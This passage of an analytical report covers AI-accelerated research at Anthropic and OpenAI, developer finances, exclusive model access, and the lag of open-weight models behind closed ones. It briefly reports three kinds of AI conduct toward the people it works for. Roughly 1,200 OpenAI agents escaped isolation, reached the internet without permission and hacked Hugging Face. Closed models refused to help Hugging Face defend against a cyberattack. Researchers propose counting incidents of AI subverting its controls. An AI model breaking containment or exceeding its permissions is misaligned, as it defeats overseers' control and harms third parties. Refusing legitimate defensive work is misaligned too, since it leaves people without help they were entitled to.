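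The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, Anthropic staff were estimating in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, up from about six times a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence and points out that speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

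People disagree about how much uplift a company needs to double its pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* quotes an Anthropic estimate that it would take roughly ten times the uplift the company was observing, or about 40-fold. Redwood's author guesses that fivefold would be enough, and understands that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eightfold. The table applies each threshold to the uplift implied by OpenAI's survey and to the two estimates by Anthropic staff, assuming that every doubling of uplift multiplies the pace by the same factor.

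| Uplift needed to double the pace | Pace if uplift is 1.7 | Pace if uplift is 4 | Pace if uplift is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (Anthropic) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 8 (AI Futures Project) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 5 (Redwood Research) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

Every figure in the last column is within the range that METR considers plausible, so its assessment cannot show which row is right. But it makes Anthropic's estimate look too cautious. METR found that the pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, by the time staff reported three times the March uplift. Anthropic had expected a doubling to require about ten times as much uplift. The figures in the first column fit OpenAI's 17% surprisingly well, although both numbers are too rough for the match to be strong evidence.

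Even a real doubling could be a one-time boost from better agents, so it would not show that the research loop sustains itself. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

### What the companies have to gain

Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public when it published its June figures. METR's assessment appeared in November, the month Anthropic planned to go public. Investors may pay more for a company whose product seems to be speeding up its own improvement. Impressive figures also help a company recruit researchers and sell coding agents to other firms.

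The companies may have reasons to understate the acceleration as well as to exaggerate it. In the same June report, Anthropic wrote that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that the company published its September figures. Evidence of rapid acceleration supports such calls, but it may also bring regulation that the companies dislike. A developer that has found a way to speed up its research also has a good reason to hide it from rivals.

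According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with internal data and judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group Says* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show others how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but without that evidence outsiders must take METR's central judgement largely on trust. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible and thinks Anthropic should publish reports as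 detailed as OpenAI's.

### What outsiders want to know

Researchers have proposed metrics that would be harder to misread than lines of code. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as compute, rather than staff. That share should rise if AI is replacing researchers, but it would also rise if experiments became more expensive. Another is how researchers divide their time, which would show where people remain the bottleneck. A third is the number of incidents in which AI systems subvert the work or the controls on it. Such incidents matter more as AI does more of the research.

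Experiments would provide better evidence than records of use. Cunningham and colleagues want developers to vary the staff and compute that research teams receive, and Ord wants them to report how long each round of improvement takes. Outsiders can do some of the work themselves. Epoch AI examined 7,524 sets of changes to Codex's code and had three AI models estimate how long each set would have taken a person. This method corrects for code that is long but easy to write, though not for changes that were not worth making.

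Anthropic has proposed publishing how it divides its compute. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of its research and development compute went to safety work. The company acknowledges that this percentage is an imperfect measure of effort, because safety research often needs less compute than training does. OpenAI's September report shows why such figures should cover the whole company rather than a single model. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons, the chips allocated to practice-based training of Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so total use of the chips hardly changed.

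OpenAI wants the law to require developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, but what they report would depend on how the term is defined. AISI reserves it for a process without human intervention, so under its definition a company could speed up its research several times over and still truthfully report that recursive self-improvement had not begun. Sarma and colleagues found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda, but they could not rule out that undisclosed systems do.

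The law requires much less than these proposals. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers the internal use of their models, and to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from that use. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, including the compute used in training. Neither law requires a developer to disclose how much of its research AI does or how much faster that research has become. Anthropic plans to host outside evaluators from several organisations to check such figures, but it can still decide what the public sees.

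## Financial evidence on who keeps the gains and what is reinvested

AI developers that want to sell shares to the public must disclose far more about their finances than any law requires them to disclose about their research. Their accounts help show how much of AI's value they keep and how much they spend on the next models.

### The captured share

The captured share is the developer's gain divided by the total value its AI creates. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for AI that saves it $1,000 of work, and the developer spends $60 on compute to provide it. After that cost, the AI has created $940 of value, of which the law firm keeps $900 and the developer keeps $40, so the captured share is about 4%.

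Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Profit margins rose only slightly when productivity grew quickly, and they should have risen clearly if innovators kept much of the benefit. Nordhaus inferred that an innovator captures about 7% of the benefit at first. He assumed, partly from data on patent renewals, that this share shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals imitate or overtake the innovation, which would leave less than 3% after five years and less than 1% after ten. Under other assumptions, the overall share ranges from 1.3% to 3.3%.

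This is an average, and industries differ. Nordhaus notes that drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of the value of new drugs, while farming has become much more productive without becoming especially profitable. He expected information businesses to keep little, because information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. Imitating the Encyclopaedia Britannica once required scholars, editors and a large publishing operation, but by 2004 some online encyclopaedias were free.

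AI developers may keep more of the gains than this. They can keep a model private and charge for each use, and nobody can run a frontier model without expensive chips. They can also gain from a model without selling it, by using it in their own research. But several developers sell similar models, and rivals can train on a model's outputs.

Even a captured share of 2% would not by itself stop the economic feedback loop, because Nordhaus counted only profit above a normal return on investment, and a developer pays for research before it has any profit. As in the growth models, a share that falls as models improve would threaten the loop more than a small one.

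### What users keep

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, measured the value of chatbots to people in the United States. In March 2026 they asked roughly 1,900 users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The answers implied an average value of $124.50 per user per month. Across 115 million users, this comes to $172 billion a year in benefit beyond what users pay.

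The researchers compare this with worldwide consumer revenue of about $14.2 billion in 2025, which would be about 8% of the combined total. The revenue figure is rough because it comes from a forecast that the research firm Gartner published in July 2025. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes a comparison for 2024 by two of the same researchers, which uses American figures for both user benefit and revenue. In that comparison, users gained $97 billion and developers received about $7 billion in revenue, or about 7% of the total.

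Developers' revenue is larger than their gain because they have to pay for compute to serve their users. If 40% of revenue remained after that cost, as reports suggest it did at Anthropic in 2025, the captured share would be about 3%. This is close to Nordhaus's estimate, but the two are based on different definitions of a gain, so the match may be a coincidence.

Users also varied very widely around the average. Half of them would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. People may not behave as they say they would, and the calculation leaves out any value above $500.

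A single developer could not charge close to the average value, because the survey question asked about losing every AI tool at once. Respondents used 2.6 products on average, and the value they placed on AI did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Someone who would demand $100 to give up all three might pay very little to keep any one of them.

A newer survey puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the increase since March came from additional users, while the average value per user fell slightly. Four months is a short period, but this suggests that consumers may not value AI more every time a better model appears.

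These surveys leave out the benefit to businesses, which are important customers. By September 2026 more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Developers may capture a larger share of the value from business customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. If some of those firms were already paying for AI, developers were earning revenue from them before they noticed any benefit. Such revenue depends on customers' expectations and could disappear if the benefits never arrive.

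### Falling prices and rising revenue

Falling prices pass more of the value to users. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster, dropping 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

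A 13-fold fall in price each year is about 19% a month. In Nordhaus's model, the share of the gains that an innovator captures takes a year to shrink by that much. The comparison is loose because a developer's own costs fall along with its prices, but it suggests that a developer has only a short time to profit from any particular capability. To keep its revenue steady from the same capability, it would have to sell 13 times as much every year.

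Developers have more than made up for falling prices by selling better models and far more usage. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. OpenAI's was above $40 billion, triple the figure a year earlier, and Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Part of Anthropic's lead comes from accounting, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay when they buy through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

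If frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the present world economy in about six years. You and Bye do not consider this a reasonable forecast, but it shows that growth has to slow within a few years unless AI transforms the whole economy. Anthropic's growth may already be slowing. Its revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, so quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. Even at 47% a quarter, revenue would more than quadruple in a year. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $80 billion by the end of October.

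Some of this income may come from sales that help rivals reduce Anthropic's lead. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that Anthropic earns money when other developers use Claude's outputs to train their own models, and that the filing does not show how much. Anthropic is trying to limit the practice.

### Anthropic's third quarter

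Anthropic's amended filing of November 2026, made before its first public sale of shares, gives an unusually detailed view of a frontier developer's finances. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that revenue was about 12 times as high as in the same quarter of 2025, but that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

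Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of compute bought through short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year agreements. If that compute had cost 11% less, Anthropic would have roughly broken even. The loss also includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The loss is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic cannot make money from its customers.

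Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was far larger, at $104 billion. However, $94.3 billion of this was a non-cash loss from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which changed mainly because investors now valued the company more highly.

It is more useful to compare spending on compute with revenue. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, nearly five times as much as a year earlier. Revenue grew much faster, so this spending fell from about $1.49 to $0.58 per dollar of revenue. That left about $7 billion for everything else, whereas revenue a year earlier had not covered even the compute.

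### How much of the growth investors pay for

The table compares revenue with operating costs at four developers. MiniMax and Z.ai are smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Epoch AI compiled their figures. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, OpenAI's figures come from audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified.

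| Developer and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Part of costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $27 million | $312 million | 9% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $53 million | $314 million | 17% |
| Anthropic, January–September 2025 | $2.5 billion | $7.7 billion | 33% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34.0 billion | 38% |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $34.5 billion | 96% |

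In 2025, all these companies depended mainly on outside funding, which fits the view of Cunningham and colleagues that investors' expectations finance most of developers' budgets. Anthropic's 2026 figures fit this view less well, because customers paid for almost all of its running costs.

Investors still pay for much of AI developers' future expansion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, about twice its revenue for the first nine months of the year. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, about three years of revenue at its August rate.

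OpenAI appears to depend on investors more than Anthropic does. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Compute alone would therefore cost more than a year of revenue at the annual rate OpenAI had reached in August, just over $40 billion.

Anthropic went public on 19 November. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. That is an upper limit on what the base offering raised for Anthropic. The company stated in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that existing shareholders would sell some of the shares and that it would receive nothing from those sales, but it left the numbers of shares blank. If existing shareholders sold a quarter of the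 shares, Anthropic received about $61 billion before fees. The banks running the sale could also buy extra shares from Anthropic, which would raise more for the company.

New shareholders have little power to make Anthropic pay dividends instead of reinvesting. A special share gives the company's founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can choose most of the directors.

### If expectations fall

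Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About half of the total, $447.5 billion, is due before December 2030. Spread evenly, that would be about $107 billion a year, compared with a current rate of about $40 billion a year for compute and infrastructure.

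If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of about $68 billion a year, these payments would exceed it by roughly $40 billion a year before Anthropic paid any staff. All $81 billion from the share sale would cover the difference for only about two years. If revenue doubled, it would cover the payments and leave about $29 billion a year. Anthropic is therefore betting that the economic loop will keep working for at least a few more years.

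A fall in expectations could weaken the loop before revenue fell. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, raising $65 billion meant giving investors about 7% of the company. At half that valuation, it would have to give them about 13%. A developer that could not raise enough would have to cut costs, but long-term contracts would stop it from quickly reducing its spending on compute. It might move chips from research to paying customers, which would protect its income for a while but slow work on the next model.

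Cloud companies bear much of the financial risk. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that they own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. So the loop depends on whether investors will finance the cloud companies as well as the developers.

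In August, Epoch AI nevertheless concluded from a study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute for frontier AI. A financial crash would not destroy existing data centres. Compute would probably become cheaper, and companies with other sources of income, such as Google, could use the opportunity to move ahead.

### Research and paying customers

Money spent on compute strengthens the research loop only if some of that compute goes to research. In 2024, most of OpenAI's compute spending went to research and development, about $5 billion in total, and most of that was spent on experiments.

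*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at smaller developers. Final training runs took about 23% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax (12% without its video models) and 12% at Z.ai, compared with just under 10% at OpenAI. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. These estimates are rough because Denain and Wu inferred the cost of each training run from the model's size and assumptions about chip prices and efficiency.

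Expensive experiments make it harder for a developer to keep the gains from its research, because a rival that learns which ideas worked can skip many of the failures. A company that could have copied all of OpenAI's choices in 2024 would have needed only the final runs, at about a tenth of the cost. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to confirm or reject it.

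For 2025, Epoch AI's figures also show how much compute went to customers. Anthropic's are speculative because they come from press reports.

| Developer and period | Compute for research and development | Compute for serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
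| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Anthropic has probably shifted a larger share of its compute spending to serving customers since then, but the cost of serving them must also have fallen as a share of revenue. It was about 60% of revenue in 2025. At that rate, it would have been $10.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure. If the share were now 30%, serving customers would have cost about $5.1 billion, leaving $4.8 billion for research and everything else. Research could therefore receive a smaller share of the compute budget and still get more money in that quarter than in the whole of 2025.

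Anthropic reported that customers want more compute than it has, so every chip it uses for research costs it sales. It was willing to pay extra for short-term capacity, which suggests that it was reluctant to cut either research or sales.

### What chip makers and cloud companies receive

Developers pass much of their income to suppliers. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. That payment was more than OpenAI's total revenue from customers. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

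Cloud companies in turn pay suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre. If cloud companies made no profit, about 35 cents of each dollar that Anthropic earned would go towards servers. Memory makers receive a growing share of what chip companies spend on components for AI chips. High-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the chips very quickly, makes up 63% of that spending, up from 52% at the start of 2024.

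Developers also reinvest through these payments, which buy the compute for the next model. The suppliers' profit margin weakens the loop because it reduces how much compute each dollar buys. Suppliers can raise that margin when chips are scarce, as the high price of Anthropic's short-term compute suggests. A developer's income could then double without its compute doubling.

Google designs its own chips, runs a cloud business and trains frontier models, so it keeps money that other developers pay to suppliers. It is also one of Anthropic's suppliers, so it gains from Anthropic's growth even when Anthropic wins customers from Gemini.

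### Why accounts cannot show cause

Revenue, compute and model quality have all risen together, as they would if the economic loop were working, but other explanations fit the same accounts. You and Bye distinguish progress, in which better models bring in more money, from diffusion, in which more people adopt models that are already good enough. They think the surge in 2026 may have begun when coding agents became useful enough, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If so, one improvement could keep raising revenue for years as businesses learn to use it, even if later models added little.

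A shortage of compute makes it harder to tell why a developer's revenue grew. If customers are waiting for capacity, a developer can raise its revenue by renting more chips, without improving its model. This extra revenue could pay for research, but it would not be evidence that better models earn more.

Accounts also do not record the gain from using AI in a developer's own research. They show only the cost of the compute, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much inference compute developers use for research. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in the year to September 2026. Epoch AI suggests that such rapid growth at AI developers could partly reflect staff becoming more productive with AI. But revenue per employee also rises when demand grows faster than a company can hire, so it is weak evidence about the research loop.

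A developer could separate some of these causes by offering a new model to a random half of its business customers for a few months, giving both halves enough capacity, and using its own records to compare how much they spent. This would show how much more revenue a better model brings in, one of the elasticities that nobody has yet estimated for the economic loop. The developer would also have to measure how much the extra revenue improved its next model, which would take at least one more training cycle.

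## Who gets the strongest models first and whether leads grow

Company accounts leave out what a developer gains by using a new model before anyone else can. That gain depends partly on how long the developer has the model to itself.

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic opened an early version to widespread internal use on 24 February 2026. On 7 April it gave access to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, and it decided against a general release. The public got its first model of the same class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

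Anthropic's researchers had Mythos Preview for six weeks before any partner, and for 15 weeks before the company sold anything similar to the public. They gave their fourfold estimate of AI's uplift in March, during the exclusive period. Rivals were using AI too, so the advantage was smaller than fourfold. Suppose publicly available models gave rivals a twofold uplift, and research speed rises with the cube root of effective labour. Anthropic's research would have run about 1.26 times as fast as that of an otherwise equal rival, and 15 weeks of exclusive use would have added about four weeks to its lead.

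Anthropic saw no sign in April that such gains were compounding. Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than expected from the previous trend, but the company attributed this to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It was less confident in that view than it had been for any earlier model.

OpenAI's o3 is an older example. Epoch AI dates its publication to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, almost four months later. OpenAI may have kept improving o3 in between, so part of the delay was probably time spent finishing the product.

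In November 2026, OpenAI also had an unreleased model that predicted text better than GPT-6.2, which it had released that month. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of the company's models, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out the gap between the two models in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Log-perplexity measures only the results of initial training, so the new model may not yet have been a useful research agent.

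Unreleased models have also produced important results before outsiders could try them. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing such models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government but withheld their methods and the dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot calculate how far ahead of public models the unreleased models were. The companies may have found different weaknesses, but similar discoveries within months of each other suggest that neither was far ahead of the other in this field.

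### Safety, cost and advantage

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the restriction. The company's next releases fit the safety explanation fairly well. Nine weeks later, it released Fable 5 with safeguards and limited Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. A company that mainly wanted a private research tool would have had little reason to sell a similar model so soon.

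The motive for a delay affects how long future head starts may last, but not the size of the current one. Delays meant to preserve an advantage are likely to get longer as models become more useful for research, while a delay for safety can end once safeguards are ready.

Safety concerns can limit a developer's own use as well. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before giving it to staff, because it might damage internal systems. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 internal OpenAI agents were meant to work on cyber tests in isolation but coordinated with one another, reached the internet without permission and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face.

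Cost restricts access even to models that anyone may download. A September report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists 64 or more AI chips for running the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. On a general index, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

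@IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the research firm RedMonk found developers of open-weight models are taking longer to release the weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons. Meta released Llama 2's weights the day it announced the model, but took 96 days with Llama 3.1 and later moved to a closed model, Muse Spark.

### Unequal access after release

Even after a general release, customers may get a more limited version than the developer has. Anthropic has "helpful only" versions of its models with no safeguards, while the public versions refuse some requests. According to @IT, closed frontier models refused to help Hugging Face respond to a cyberattack, so the company used GLM, an open-weight model from Z.ai, instead.

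Developers can also run their own models at cost, while customers pay the list price. *Behold Mythos!* lists Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $50 per million output tokens, so an agent that read two million tokens and wrote 400,000 would cost a customer $40. If running it cost Anthropic $20, Anthropic could run twice as many agents as a customer for the same money. But when customers are waiting for capacity, as Anthropic says they are, each agent it runs internally means giving up a $40 sale. The price advantage is therefore largest for a developer with spare compute.

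Customers can tune an open-weight model to their own code and data, but they start from a weaker model than a closed developer, which can tune its best model. The developer can also learn from its customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies training directly on user feedback as the first clear technical area that closed developers can dominate.

### The gap between the frontier and its followers

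Most measurements of the gap between leaders and followers compare the best closed models with the best open-weight ones. This comparison is only a rough guide, because some followers, such as Meta, now sell closed models too.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used the Epoch Capabilities Index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) compares scores on another index, which Mozilla also used. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time between its release and that of the first public closed model to score at least as well. The November gap in points comes from *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall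 behind* (Tom's Hardware).

| Date | Measured by | Lag in months | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 | 7 |
| January–May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | 4 | 8 |
| 30 April 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Not given | 6 |
| 1 September 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 | 3 |
| 4 November 2026 | Raschka | 2.1 | Not given |
| November 2026 | Artificial Analysis, revised index | Not given | 18 |
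| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 3.1 | 31 |

The points are on different scales, so only the two Epoch AI rows can be compared with each other, and they show the gap widening slightly. Artificial Analysis changed its tests between September and November, and Chinese models did worse on some of the new tests, so the jump from 3 points to 18 is poor evidence that the gap grew sixfold.

Measured in months, the gap has stayed roughly the same since late 2025, with changes no larger than the differences between measurement methods. Over a longer period it has probably narrowed. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart by the GitHub user yaroslavvb, shows the gap peaking at nearly ten months around December 2024 and falling to about two to three and a half months by mid-2026.

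Mozilla also estimated that the length of tasks that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. This is unlikely, because followers who learn from the leader have nobody to copy once they catch up.

Public benchmarks may understate how far followers trail the leaders. *How far behind are open models* estimates a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers cannot tune their models to pass. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, found Kimi K3 exceptionally strong on the usual benchmarks but also somewhat brittle. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch AI put GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

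### Why months and points can disagree

Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's estimate that the gap between open and closed models fell from about 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost zero in February 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind the frontier. Both can be right, because if the leader's score hardly changes for four months, a follower can match it and still be four months late.

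The lag in months is also very sensitive to small differences in score, because the top score rises in steps. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier. If Kimi K2.5 had scored one point lower, o3 would have matched it, and the lag would have been over nine months. The 95% interval for Kimi K2.5's score is almost ten points wide.

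Looking for the first model to match or beat the follower also tends to understate the lag, because that model may be considerably better than the follower. This may help explain why Edwards and Emberson find an average lag of only four months, even though they compare the average gap of 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

People also disagree because the pace of progress changes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's log-perplexity data. The measure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Microsoft has reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model, measured on OpenAI's test data. OpenAI's models began to solve major open problems in mathematics at about 0.76.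 Going from 0.819 to 0.76 would take four and a half months at OpenAI's recent pace, but 2.7 years at its earlier pace.

No single benchmark can fix these problems, because tests that separate today's best models are useless for comparing the best models of 2023. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history into eras and uses different benchmarks for each. This makes each comparison fairer, but it also makes the comparisons harder to combine into one trend.

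### Changes of leader

For most of the period since GPT-4, no one company has stayed in front, which suggests that early gains have not given any developer a lasting advantage. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for roughly a year from March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

In the index's scores for released models, Google took first place from OpenAI with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. OpenAI regained it in December with GPT-5.2, Google took it again in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI retook it in March with GPT-5.4 Pro. The leads were often less than two points, well within the margin of error, so chance may explain some of these changes. No company's lead was clearly growing.

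More recently, Anthropic has done better. Fable 5 topped the Artificial Analysis index when it came out in June, and Fable 5.2 led both that index in November and the one Raschka used in December. These snapshots don't show whether Anthropic led continuously in between. Its lead is narrow. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index only at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, it ties with its closest competitors at 62 points.

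The changes in first place are evidence against any one company having a lasting advantage, but a small group of companies could still have one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could keep overtaking each other while other developers fall behind.

### Compute and revenue are more concentrated

A small group is more likely to stay ahead if its members can buy far more compute than anyone else. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release. Chinese companies trying to catch up also face US export controls. Tom's Hardware describes reports that the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and that Z.ai delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

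However, more training compute does not guarantee a better model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5, which scored within two points of it less than six months later. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, six months of progress would explain a factor of only 1.7. Copying, better research or tuning for benchmarks may explain the rest. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, apparently used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored lower. The compute estimates for both GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

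Compute may matter more for research and for serving customers than for a single training run. A developer with more compute can test more ideas and run more agents, but estimates of training compute don't reflect either advantage.

Revenue is concentrated too, at least on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers use many different models. Closed models took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025, although open-weight models processed nearly a third of the tokens by late 2025. On those figures, closed models earned about 12 times as much per token as open-weight models. By June 2026, the five models that processed the most tokens there were all open-weight. Followers can therefore gain most of the usage without earning the income to pay for their next models.

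### How followers catch up

One way for developers to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and within a week the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were using distillation illicitly. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

The dispute may soon become easier to settle. In October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning. DeepSeek is reportedly having difficulty as a result. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months if distillation becomes harder. If the lag grew soon after the defences improved, that would suggest copying had helped keep it short. But chip rules tightened at about the same time, so researchers would have to separate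 the two effects, for example by comparing Chinese followers with followers that have plenty of chips.

Followers can also learn from what others publish. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, four months before DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek made R1's weights public, and its chatbot displayed the model's full reasoning. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* credits this release with reviving open-weight development across China. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing a chart of OpenAI's log-perplexity would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought shared safety measures were worth it.

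The effect of staff moves is harder to measure, because nobody records what a researcher takes to a new employer. It can be very large, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

These channels also limit what a restricted release can achieve. In October 2026, less than seven months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. This is easier than finding the flaws, but anyone with enough chips can run GLM 5.3. Anthropic and OpenAI also seem to expect their cryptographic discoveries to spread. They now plan to move their own systems to safer standards by mid-2027 instead of several years from now, and they note in their statement that American developers are not the only ones doing research.

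### When a growing lead would become visible

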